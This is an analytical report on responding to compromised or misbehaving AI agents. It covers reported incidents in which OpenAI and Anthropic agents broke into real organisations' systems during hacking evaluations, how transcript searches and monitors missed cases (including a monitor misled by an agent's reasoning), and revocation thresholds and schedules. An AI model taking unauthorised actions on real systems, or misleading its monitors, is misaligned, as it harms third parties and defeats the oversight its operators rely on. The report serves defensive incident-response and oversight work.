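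That rule covers only the decision. The whole delay has three parts:

**time to pause ≤ alert delay + decision time + shutdown time**

OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports the same target for another kind of monitoring, which adds roughly 20 per cent to computing costs. If the alert and the decision each take half an hour, an hour passes before anyone starts to stop the work. At the average pace in Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents would take about 160 more actions in that hour.

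To shorten the last part, OpenAI is building tools that halt work across the company by workload, type of agent or evaluation. These would have let responders stop every ExploitGym run at once on 19 July. They might not catch a forgotten checkpoint in an unrelated project, so they should also be able to stop everything derived from a given model. The rule still depends on paged staff answering, but OpenAI is working on automatic termination for cases where they do not.

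The plan also needs a strict rule that an alert counts as false only if the activity did not happen or stayed within the agent's permissions. The scan on 27 June was real, but a responder could have called the alert false because a hacking test had caused it. OpenAI describes this rule in connection with its reasoning monitors, but the June and July alerts came from other systems, so the rule should also cover ordinary security tools.

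OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and no such monitors were running on these evaluations. But OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident, so detecting the same incident is an easy test. Passing it is little evidence that the monitors would catch agents that misbehave in new ways or write less about what they are doing.

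### What OpenAI could have known

OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary on 26 August. In the report it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it wrote that they should have.

By 5 July, OpenAI's staff had seen forbidden internet access, a message board, a network scan and an administrator-level takeover. They should have kept the evaluation paused until someone had considered these observations together. OpenAI could not have known about the flaws that its agents were the first to discover, and it had no evidence of an attack on Hugging Face before 16 July, but it did not need to foresee the attack to keep the evaluation paused.

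Outsiders have examined the agents' behaviour more closely than the company's decisions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent working at OpenAI's premises. Forlini notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day of the restart, so it leaves out the June alert, the 5 July response and the cleanup after 19 July. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had hired the company to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

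More evidence may come from legal investigations. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents. Those records could show why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June and who approved the restart on 7 July.

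## Anthropic's review of past evaluation runs, July to September 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic develops the Claude models and, like OpenAI, tests their hacking skills with the usual safeguards switched off. It reviewed what the agents had already done rather than running them again, and found three break-ins it had not known about.

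### What the first search found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Each run has a transcript that records the agent's instructions, written reasoning and tool use. People could not have read that many transcripts quickly, so Anthropic used AI agents to search them.

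The search found three incidents in six runs. In each case the agent was trying to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company, in a test environment built by an outside firm called Irregular. The prompt told the agent that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The agents entered the systems of three real organisations:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of customer data.
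- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from it to enter the company's database.
- An internal research model broke into one company's web application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. It was still trying to contact the third on 30 July, and by 9 September it had notified everyone affected.

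Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to how often an agent will attack a real system. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise, and many of the 141,006 may never have given the agent a reason to look beyond its target. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) treats Anthropic's account as preliminary and notes that it does not establish a recurrence rate. The share of runs of that one exercise that went wrong would be more useful for readmission decisions.

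### The pause and the staged restart

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, as soon as it saw transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and before it had confirmed any break-in. OpenAI's on-call staff had more evidence than this on 27 June but let their evaluation continue.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what had to be in place before each kind of work resumed.

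| What Anthropic paused | What it required before restarting | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, a check of recent transcripts, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running again |
| External cyber evaluations of unreleased models | A set of safety practices for outside partners | Running again |
| Higher-risk training environments | A version of the monitor adapted for training | Most training running, some environments still paused |

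The evaluation monitor checks each action before it takes effect. If the agent is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Before every evaluation, outside partners must confirm that the test environment is sealed. They also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and they check that the exercise can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. Prompts must now include an instruction not to use the internet. The old prompts only included a statement that the agent had no access. If the seal fails, the instruction still applies, whereas the statement becomes false and may lead the agent to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

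The training environments, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, stayed paused for several weeks. Anthropic had to adapt the monitor for them because a model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it may learn to avoid detection. At the end of August, some environments were waiting for manual review and others for an updated monitor. Anthropic gave no date for either group.

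Manual review is not fully reliable. Anthropic admits that its human reviewers had earlier dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. Dismissing a warning should therefore require a second person's approval.

### The fourth incident

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January, three months before the earliest incident in the July announcement. It also occurred during a cyber evaluation with accidental internet access, and SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that Irregular built this test too. The July review was meant to find runs of this kind.

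According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search mistakenly left out a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering files for METR, which had agreed to review the incidents. Because the July review failed to collect these transcripts, even a perfect reviewer of its 141,006 runs would have missed the incident in them.

On 2 September, a week before the disclosure, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not told him which dates, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents (Casar, 2026). The disclosure showed why it mattered which runs the review had covered. A review should begin with a list of every place where the company stores transcripts and the number of runs in each. The company should then check these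 numbers against billing or scheduling records, which would reveal a missing set of runs.

Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These included transcripts from training runs and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

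The wider search gives better evidence than the July result, mainly because it depended much less on guessing where the problem might be. But finding the four incidents was an easy test because the designers already knew about them, as with OpenAI's improved monitors. Even in a fair test, finding four out of four would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a search that catches only 47 per cent of incidents.

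### What a search can miss

A search covers only the records that exist and are accessible. Anthropic writes that it "generally" stores the records of its benchmark tests, so some may be missing. It also writes that it usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs had ended. Transcripts are an incomplete record of harm, because an agent may not see how its action affected the other system. Network logs separately record which outside systems an agent contacted. Casar asked whether Anthropic or Irregular had collected these logs and who was responsible for reading them. Siddik recommends keeping both transcripts and network logs.

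In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts did not add this incident to its count of four, presumably because the institute held the records. A developer's incident response plan should therefore include asking every outside tester to run the same search and report the result.

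The search criteria also limited the review. Anthropic looked for internet access because OpenAI's agents had used it, and the filter in the wider search excluded about 472 million transcripts from Claude's review. Those transcripts could include one from an agent that damaged an internal system without mentioning a public address. Searching for signs that an agent was having difficulty would make the review less dependent on the last known incident. In the January run, the agent accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. A search for repeated attempts to stop could have found that run without mentioning the internet.

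Using a model as the reviewer adds the risk that the agent's written reasoning will mislead it. Anthropic tested one of its routine monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, on the first three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would cause a different problem, since the monitor probably caught the research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had done. The reviewer should read each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and pass it to a person if either reading raises a concern.

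In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. In September, Anthropic withdrew this account and conceded that it had relied too much on what the agents wrote about their own beliefs.

### Estimating what the search missed

A company can estimate what share of real incidents its search would find by planting known examples. Someone outside the review team prepares altered transcripts that each contain a break-in and hides them among the real ones. The share of planted transcripts that the search finds is the estimate.

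If the search finds 18 of 20 planted transcripts, the best estimate is that it catches 90 per cent of such incidents. With only 20 examples, though, the true figure could be from about 68 to 99 per cent. If the same search found four real incidents, the estimated total would be between four and six.

The planted transcripts have to go into the original storage systems before the search team collects anything. Adding them after collection would test only the reading stage, and Anthropic's search failed before that. They should also differ from the known cases, with some containing reasoning that explains the harm away and others involving no internet access. The person who plants them should keep a private list so the company can remove them afterwards and nobody mistakes them for real incidents.

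Planting works only for the kinds of incident that someone thought to invent. For the rest, a second reviewer can read a random sample of the runs that the search cleared. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, a simple rule gives the 95 per cent limit:

**largest likely share of bad runs ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs read**

If a reviewer read a sample of 3,000 runs and found no bad ones, up to one run in 1,000 could still be bad, or about 141 of Anthropic's 141,006. If six of the 141,006 were bad, the reviewer would have to read about 55,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

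The second reviewer should therefore spend most of their time on the riskiest runs and check a smaller random sample of the others. Anthropic's four incidents suggest where to look first, since all came from one partner's environments and in three the agent had trouble reaching its intended target.

The second reviewer should also work differently from the first. Anthropic's July search found three of the four incidents that its wider search found, which suggests that it caught about 75 per cent. But both searches used Claude, so both would miss anything that Claude tends to overlook. A different company's model, or a person, would be a more independent check.

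Any organisation that reports that a search found nothing should also publish a figure of this kind. In August METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update. This finding is reassuring only to the extent that the scan would have detected such hacking if it had occurred.

METR's investigation of Anthropic could provide an outside check. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week agreement that includes access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That access is broader than the seven days OpenAI asked its outside reviewers to examine. METR would learn most by drawing its own sample from Anthropic's storage, because a set Anthropic selected might have the same gaps as the July search.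 METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was separate from the investigation of the break-ins, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

### Reading old runs and running agents again

Stored transcripts are the only way to find out whom an agent has already harmed and what it took. Searching them can be quick, but understanding them takes much longer. Anthropic found its first three incidents within about a day. It published its detailed assessment almost seven weeks later, and by then it had studied only three of the four incidents in depth. In a separate project, the UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from its safety tests, many of them dozens of pages long.

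Running the agents again to look for a rare event would take far more computing than reviewing old transcripts. If one run in 23,500 goes wrong and each run takes ten hours (about the length of Anthropic's shortest incident), an operator would need roughly 235,000 hours of agent time to expect one repeat. New runs are more useful when they recreate the conditions that caused the trouble. They can also test an agent after its operator has changed its model, instructions or tools, which old transcripts can't do.

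Replaying a stored run from a chosen point uses fewer resources and helps explain why an agent acted as it did. Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 at the point where it was about to attack the real company, and the agent went ahead in about 69 per cent of replays. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23 per cent, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. The operator's instructions therefore need to state what the agent is authorised to access.

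In July, Anthropic took some comfort from a transcript in which the research model decided to stop. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5 per cent of the time. The original transcript was accurate, but a single run could not show that stopping was unusual, so one instance of good behaviour is not enough reason for an operator to readmit an agent.

| Question | Stored transcripts | Replays from a stored point | New runs |
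|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did the agent harm? | Yes, if the records are complete | No | No |
| Why did it act that way? | Partly | Often the best evidence | Partly |
| How often would it do so again? | Only for conditions that have already occurred | From that point onwards | Yes, for the conditions tested |
| Is a changed agent safer? | No | A first indication | Yes, if the test is realistic |

The main difficulty with new runs is making them realistic. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercises and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, against 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about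 why newer models behave better in tests. Better training may have changed them, or they may be recognising the test. More runs of the same simulation won't settle this. An operator can get better evidence from transcripts of the agent's real work after readmission, where a model that behaves well only in tests may behave differently.

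## When to revoke and in what order

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations before it had confirmed any break-in. DigiCert, Salesloft, ConnectWise and OpenAI all took longer to act. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the times below measure how long each took to stop its agents' runs, which was its main bulk action.

| Case | First known warning | What led to action | Time to bulk revocation | What the operator missed |
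|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiCert, 2024 | An outside researcher's question in July | Engineers found the cause on 28 July | 160 hours from finding the cause | The fault itself, in its first spot checks |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | No published date before Salesloft's notice of 20 August | Google's wider warning on 28 August, the day Salesforce blocked Drift | 8 days from the notice | Tokens for services other than Salesforce |
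| ConnectWise, 2026 | Suspicious activity on 14, 15 or 16 October, depending on the source | Unauthorised sign-ins to customers' tenants | About 47 hours from the first known sign-in to the shutdown of Cloud Backup's access | Credentials planted on other companies' applications |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Forbidden internet access in late May | An alert on 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes from the alert until responders began stopping runs | A stolen signing key and one saved version of the model |
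| Anthropic, 2026 | Transcripts on 23 July that suggested internet access | The same transcripts | The same day | Transcripts containing a fourth break-in |

OpenCode would be a sixth case, but it has not said when the intruder got in, so nobody outside the company can tell how long it took to respond.

We can't rank the operators by these times, because each starts from a different event. The other columns show that in every case except DigiCert's, the operator's first action or search left out something with the same cause. DigiCert avoided this because it had issued every certificate and could eventually list them all. Outsiders also mattered in at least three cases: the researcher wrote to DigiCert, Google warned Drift's customers, and OpenAI made its announcement two days before Anthropic began its search. An outside report should therefore reach the on-call responder as quickly as an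 internal alert.

All five problems were real, so the table can't be used to estimate how often such warnings are false. Each operator has to estimate that from its own alerts.

### Triggers by shared cause

An alert about one agent matters to other agents only if they share the part that failed. A revocation trigger should specify that part so responders know which agents to stop.

| Shared part | Agents to include | Sign that a compromise is probable |
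|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Every agent in every tenant that accepts tokens signed with the key | An intruder had administrator access to the service that issues tokens |
| Application identity | Every agent in every tenant that has approved the application, including former customers' tenants | The application signs in from outside the vendor's own network |
| Tool | Every agent that has loaded the affected version | The released file differs from the one its developer built |
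| Model | Every agent that runs the model or a descendant of it | Agents in unrelated tenants take the same forbidden action |
| Agent memory | Every agent that reads or writes the shared memory | The same unexplained instruction appears in several agents' memories |

The ConnectWise breach shows how evidence about a shared identity builds up. On 13 and 14 October, someone used a single hosting address to guess passwords at four law firms, according to Help Net Security. Nothing about these attempts suggested a link to ConnectWise. On 15 October, the backup application signed in from the same address, although Huntress told customers that the application's legitimate traffic came from Microsoft's own network, ITPro reports. One such sign-in was reason for suspicion. The sign-ins then moved through other tenants a few seconds apart and in a fixed order, which suggested a script was working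 through a list.

A single customer would have seen only its own entry in that sequence. Triggers for revoking a shared identity therefore depend on someone who can see many tenants at once, such as the vendor, the sign-in service or a monitoring firm.

Responders also need to know where a compromise can persist. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, matches each route of attack to the place where it persists, such as a token, the agent's memory or the software update channel. Revoking tokens would not fix a compromised update channel, which could deliver the same malicious tool again.

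Memory triggers need the widest scope of revocation. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that an agent with permission only to draft text can still pass a corrupted instruction to an agent with more power. In one worked example, agents of two types each infect, on average, fewer than one other agent of their own type. But the two types also infect each other, which raises the overall rate to 1.092, so each generation of infected agents is about 9 per cent larger than the last. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store reduces the rate to 0.381, and the spread dies out. Matsuoka chose these rates for illustration and found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of a complete attack of the kind the paper describes. Still, the example is a good reason to cut messages between agents early, even for agents with few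 permissions.

### Who may act alone

The stronger the evidence, the fewer approvals responders should need.

| Evidence | Meaning | Who may act alone | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | One sign of compromise that could still have an innocent cause | The on-call responder | Stop new deployments and token issue for up to 30 minutes |
| Probable | Two signs from independent sources, or one that the agents' permitted work cannot explain | The incident commander | Cut connections and revoke every agent that depends on the shared part |
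| Confirmed | Responders have verified the misuse, for example by finding a working token that the issuer never made | Any on-call responder, if the commander does not answer within 10 minutes | Carry out the whole sequence |

Stopping the issue of new tokens is a suitable first step for one person to take, because agents that already hold tokens keep working until those tokens expire. If tokens last 60 minutes and expire at evenly spread times, a 15-minute stop affects only about a quarter of the agents, and the responder can reverse it at once if the alarm proves false.

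Once the compromise is confirmed, responders should be able to revoke without asking permission. An executive who wants a delay should have to give the reason in writing.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, has the most detailed published division of these powers. In its sample table of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does the work, and they consult legal staff. Consulting a lawyer is sensible during working hours but can delay the response by hours at night, so lawyers should approve the criteria for taking a model offline in advance. Microsoft adds that the commander does not have to be the best technical expert in the room, which makes it easier to have a commander available at all hours.

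### A threshold for acting on suspicion

Suppose an investigation will take h hours to determine whether a compromise is real. Let p be the probability that it is, L the loss for each hour a real compromise continues, and C the loss from a needless shutdown.

If the operator waits and the compromise is real, it loses L × h, so the expected cost of waiting is p × L × h. If it revokes immediately and the compromise is not real, it wastes C, so the expected cost of revoking is (1 − p) × C. A real compromise requires a shutdown sooner or later, so that cost is the same under both choices and cancels out. Revoking is cheaper when p × L × h is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

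**revoke now if p > C ÷ (C + L × h)**

With C = $200,000, L = $100,000 and h = 12, the threshold is 200,000 ÷ 1,400,000, or about 14 per cent. The operator should then revoke even when the alarm is probably false. The length of the investigation makes a large difference:

| Time needed to investigate | Revoke now if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80 per cent |
| 2 hours | 50 per cent |
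| 12 hours | 14 per cent |
| 24 hours | 8 per cent |

The first row supports a short, fixed check such as the one in OpenAI's 30-minute rule. An open-ended investigation is much harder to justify, because the expected loss keeps growing and there is no deadline for an answer.

Someone woken at night can't reliably tell a 14 per cent chance of compromise from a 20 per cent one, so it helps that the operator can do most of the estimating beforehand by checking how past alerts turned out. If 3 of the last 20 alerts of one kind were real, the next one has about a 15 per cent chance of being real before anyone looks at other evidence, and the operator can write into the plan that this is enough to justify revocation.

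The operator also has to count everyone's losses, because a vendor bears much of the loss from a needless shutdown while its customers may bear most of the harm from a real compromise. If the vendor in this example counted only a tenth of L, its threshold would rise from 14 to 62.5 per cent, and it would wait through many real compromises while its customers were harmed.

The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily and stops when the operator revokes, but intruders often do their most lasting damage early. Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that the group sometimes gained privileged access within about three hours of first targeting an organisation, and then secured a way to return. If waiting gives an intruder a 50 per cent chance of planting credentials that will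 cost $2 million to find and undo, the expected loss from waiting rises by $1 million and the threshold falls to about 8 per cent.

Some harm, such as sending patients' records to a stranger, is irreversible and can't sensibly be given a monetary value. If an agent that could cause such harm is suspected of being compromised, the plan should require revoking it without first calculating whether revocation is worthwhile.

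The formula also counts a needless shutdown as a financial cost, but stopping some agents can injure people. If an agent sorts alarms in a hospital, C includes the harm from alarms that nobody sees. Raising the threshold until the operator almost never revokes would leave a compromised agent handling the alarms, which could be worse. It is better to reduce C beforehand by having staff ready to take over. Needless shutdowns also do more damage when they are repeated, since customers who lose service three times in a month may leave.

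### Automatic shutdown or narrow containment

Speed is the main argument for an automatic shutdown. Microsoft observes that a faulty AI system can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first one. It also argues that a needless escalation does little harm, while a late one can do a great deal. The group behind the ConnectWise breach made as many as 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute during its wider campaign, according to Computer Crime Research Center.

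People also miss alerts. In the July 2026 intrusion by AI agents, detection worked, but the alerts arrived over a weekend with the wrong severity and nobody paged the person on call, according to lessons that SANS, a security training organisation, drew from a debrief. An automatic shutdown doesn't depend on someone answering a phone, and it happens even if a manager wants a test finished on time.

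Supporters of narrow containment want to keep services running. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, accept that a full shutdown may be the safest choice but warn that it is costly. They recommend graduated steps, including the ability to cut one agent off from one connected service within minutes without redeploying the whole application.

I would put the case for narrow steps more strongly. A cheap action is worth taking on much weaker evidence.

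If disconnecting one service costs $10,000 and prevents half the loss, the threshold for disconnecting it in the earlier example is 10,000 ÷ 610,000, or less than 2 per cent. Responders could therefore disconnect the service long before a full shutdown made sense.

False alarms are the main weakness of automatic shutdown. Suppose a platform has 4,000 agents, each with a one in 10,000 chance per day of setting off a false severe alert. That is 0.4 false alerts a day, so if each one stopped the whole platform, the platform would shut down needlessly every two and a half days. Requiring two alerts within the same hour would reduce this to about once every 300 days, provided the false alarms were independent. They would not be independent if a faulty update to the monitor set off alerts for every agent at once. An attacker could also imitate a compromise to cause an outage.

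Narrow containment fails when responders misjudge how far the compromise extends, and operators in four of the five cases missed something on their first attempt. Narrow containment isn't possible when a signing key has been stolen.

Software can automatically pause a single agent or stop issuing tokens to a group, since both steps are easy to reverse. A person should decide on a platform-wide revocation, unless a signing key is confirmed stolen or nobody answers a severe alert.

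### The order of actions

Once someone has decided to revoke, the order of the steps matters almost as much as their speed.

| Step | Why it comes at this point | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new deployments and token issue | Agents could otherwise replace cancelled tokens within seconds | Step 2 |
| 2. Cut outward connections | Data stops leaving, and an intruder's commands stop arriving | Step 1 |
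| 3. Preserve records | Later steps change or erase them | Step 4 |
| 4. Replace signing keys | A thief with the old key can make new tokens | Step 3 |
| 5. Cancel tokens and identities | This ends the access that responders know about | Preparation for steps 6 and 7 |
| 6. Search for planted credentials | Some access survives step 5 | Step 7 |
| 7. Rebuild servers, tools and memory | Trusted copies remove changes that a search can miss | Step 6 |
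| 8. Reissue credentials | New credentials are safe only on clean systems | Nothing before it |

If responders cancel tokens before they stop issuing new ones, the agents will request replacements. If 4,000 agents each retry every 10 seconds, all of them could have new tokens within 10 seconds of the cancellation.

Cancelling tokens before replacing a stolen signing key also fails, because the thief can sign new tokens without the issuer. OpenAI notes that agents with its stolen key did not have to maintain a foothold in the system. Responders who searched for planted accounts first could have found none and wrongly concluded that the system was clean.

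Responders have to create the new key on a machine the intruder has not reached. If the intruder controls the server that issues tokens, a new key stored there is as exposed as the old one. In that case, responders have to rebuild that one server before step 4.

Waiting for tokens to expire is not a safe substitute for cancelling them. During the July incident, OpenAI's Artifactory service issued access tokens that were valid for a year.

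Published advice conflicts over steps 2 and 3. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft recommends containing first and investigating in parallel. Copying first may take a few minutes for one server, but for 4,000 agents, at three minutes each and 20 at a time, it would take 10 hours and cost $1 million at the earlier rate of loss.

CoSAI also tells responders to contain an incident without destroying evidence. Responders can do both by cutting the agents' connections and pausing them, which keeps their working memory intact for copying. Shutting them down would erase it. The log feed and the responders' own access have to stay open so that responders can still see what is happening. According to Computer Crime Research Center, Microsoft advised organisations affected by the ConnectWise breach to save their logs before making changes. That order made sense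 for them because ConnectWise had already shut off the stolen identities.

The search in step 6 must start from an early enough date. Huntress told administrators to check for credentials added since 13 October, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). ConnectWise suggested that the sign-in review might go back to 1 October, and Microsoft later dated the wider campaign to September. Responders should therefore start reading from the first date they are given, but check every existing credential, whenever it was added.

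An intruder can also use one planted credential to create another. Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* reports the company's advice to investigate any other identity that was changed or used during the suspicious activity. Each of these identities may have changed others, so the search has to continue until a full pass finds nothing new. A period without suspicious activity is weak evidence that the search is complete. Cybernews reports that ConnectWise had seen no successful activity in the environments it monitored since 05:00 on 17 October, but intruders would use planted credentials in customers' tenants, which ConnectWise could not monitor.

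Reissuing credentials before the search ends may give the intruder the new ones. The failed rotation at Trivy, a security scanner, shows that replacing credentials is not enough by itself to keep an intruder out.

### A schedule for 600 tenants and 4,000 agents

A hypothetical platform has 4,000 agents that handle refunds and appointments for 600 tenants, with the same costs as in the earlier example. At 02:00 on a Saturday, a monitor flags an unfamiliar administrator account on the server that issues tokens. The on-call responder estimates a one in ten chance of a compromise, which is too low for a full revocation but high enough to stop issuing tokens.

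Ten minutes later, the responder finds sign-ins to nine tenants from an unknown address. The incident commander now thinks a compromise is more likely than not. A full investigation would take 12 hours, and the probability is already far above the 14 per cent threshold, so the commander orders the revocation.

| Time | Who leads | Action | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00–02:15 | On-call responder | Stops deployments and token issue, and calls the incident commander | A test agent cannot get a token |
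| 02:15–02:30 | Network engineer | Cuts outward connections and messages between agents | A test agent can reach only the log feed |
| 02:30–03:30 | Records lead | Pauses the agents, then copies the issuing server's disk, the shared logs and 200 agents | A second person can open the copies |
| 02:30–03:30 | Identity lead | Makes a new signing key on an unaffected machine and withdraws the old one | Every service rejects a token signed with the old key |
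| 03:30–04:30 | Identity lead | Cancels all tokens and disables the agents' identities | Test sign-ins fail in every tenant |
| 04:30–10:30 | Search lead | Scans every tenant for unexplained credentials and roles | All 600 tenants have a result |
| 04:30–16:30 | Platform engineer | Rebuilds servers, tools and memory on new machines | The files match approved versions |
| 10:30–20:30 | Search lead | Has six reviewers check the tenants that the scan flagged | Someone has accounted for or removed every credential |
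| 20:30 | Incident commander | Decides whether to reissue credentials to a first group | The search and the rebuild are both complete |

The scan takes six hours if each tenant needs six minutes and the software checks ten at a time. If it flags 30 tenants and each needs two hours of review, six people can finish the reviews in ten hours. Overlapping the tasks saves 13 of the 31.5 hours they would take one after another.

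The first 200 agents the records lead copies should be all those in the nine affected tenants (about 60, at the platform's average) plus a random sample of the rest. Copying the other 3,800 takes until 13:00. The platform engineer rebuilds on new machines to avoid overwriting agents that haven't been copied yet.

At one action every 10 seconds each, the agents could have taken 720,000 actions by the time the network engineer finished at 02:30. If the commander had waited 12 hours, they could have taken about 17 million. Most would be harmless, but someone would have to identify the harmful ones.

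Forty of the agents sort alarms for 12 hospitals. At 02:15 the critical-services lead and a colleague start phoning the hospitals so that staff can take over. At five minutes a call, they finish at 02:45. Until a hospital confirms the takeover, its agents keep a single connection to its alarm system. This exception can't last beyond 03:30, when services start rejecting the old signing key. Giving safety-critical agents a separate key beforehand would remove that deadline, unless the intruder had stolen both keys.

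The schedule lasts more than 18 hours, so every role needs a deputy. Microsoft warns that exhaustion can impair judgement in long incidents and recommends structured handovers. The commander who took the first call should hand over by mid-morning, well before the decision to reissue.

The schedule also assumes that the tenants are part of the platform's own service, where the search lead can inspect them. If the agents worked inside customers' Microsoft tenants, as ConnectWise's software did, 600 customers would have to do the search, which could take weeks.

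### What published guidance leaves out

Most published guidance covers one AI system at a time. CoSAI gives useful advice for different designs, such as disabling an agent's tools or resetting its memory and isolating its sessions. It also maps its advice to the functions in NIST's framework, placing revoking leaked keys under Respond and validating restored models under Recover. These functions group related work, but they don't specify whether responders should replace a signing key before or after cancelling tokens.

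CoSAI is inconsistent about when to revoke or rotate keys. Its quick-start table includes revoking leaked keys in containment, but its executive summary puts the rotation of keys and tokens under eradication and recovery. A team that followed only the summary might leave a stolen signing key working until containment ended.

CoSAI also suggests switching to a safe snapshot or an earlier model. This restores service quickly, but Matsuoka warns that an ordinary rollback can bring back a dormant instruction. The team therefore needs evidence that the snapshot predates the compromise and must check the agents' memory and tools separately from the model.

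Microsoft divides its response into tactical measures within the first hour, wider measures over the next 24 hours, and a slower fix for the cause. The imagined platform's schedule roughly fits these stages. But Microsoft's examples mainly concern harmful outputs, where responders can block a known input or add a filter. Neither measure would stop a thief who holds a valid token.

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend a tested containment playbook for every AI system, but when 50 systems share a signing key, their playbooks may all assign the same identity lead at once. SANS comes closer to addressing this problem by asking how long a team would need to rotate every credential, and when the team last did so in practice rather than on paper. It also suggests rehearsing two or more serious incidents in the same week.

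CoSAI asks for inventories of datasets, models, prompts and dependencies. On a platform that serves many tenants, responders also need a current list of the tenants that rely on each key, identity, tool, model and memory store. Each customer's contract should establish who may act inside the customer's tenant and whether the customer may refuse or delay a revocation.

Dehghantanha proposes time to contain as a measure of success. This is clear enough for one agent, but an average across 600 tenants can hide failures. If responders contain 594 tenants in one hour and the last six in three days, the average is about 1.7 hours, although an intruder could have used those six tenants for 72 hours. The platform should report the time taken to contain the last tenant alongside the average.

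## What to tell customers, affected outsiders and authorities

A platform that stops 4,000 agents overnight can't use one announcement for customers, affected outsiders and authorities. Its customers will face a backlog of refunds and appointments. Some of the agents may have entered systems whose owners have never heard of the platform, and the law may require a report to the authorities.

| Audience | What it needs first | What can wait |
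|---|---|---|
| Customers whose agents stopped | When the agents stopped, and what staff must now do by hand | The cause |
| Outsiders whose systems an agent touched | Which system, when, what the agent did there and any flaw it used | Why the agent did it |
| Authorities | Whether the activity is continuing, who else is exposed and whom to phone | A full count of the organisations affected |

Affected outsiders are much harder to reach than customers, who have a contract and contact details on file. OpenAI has had to find many such outsiders.

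### OpenAI's search for affected outsiders

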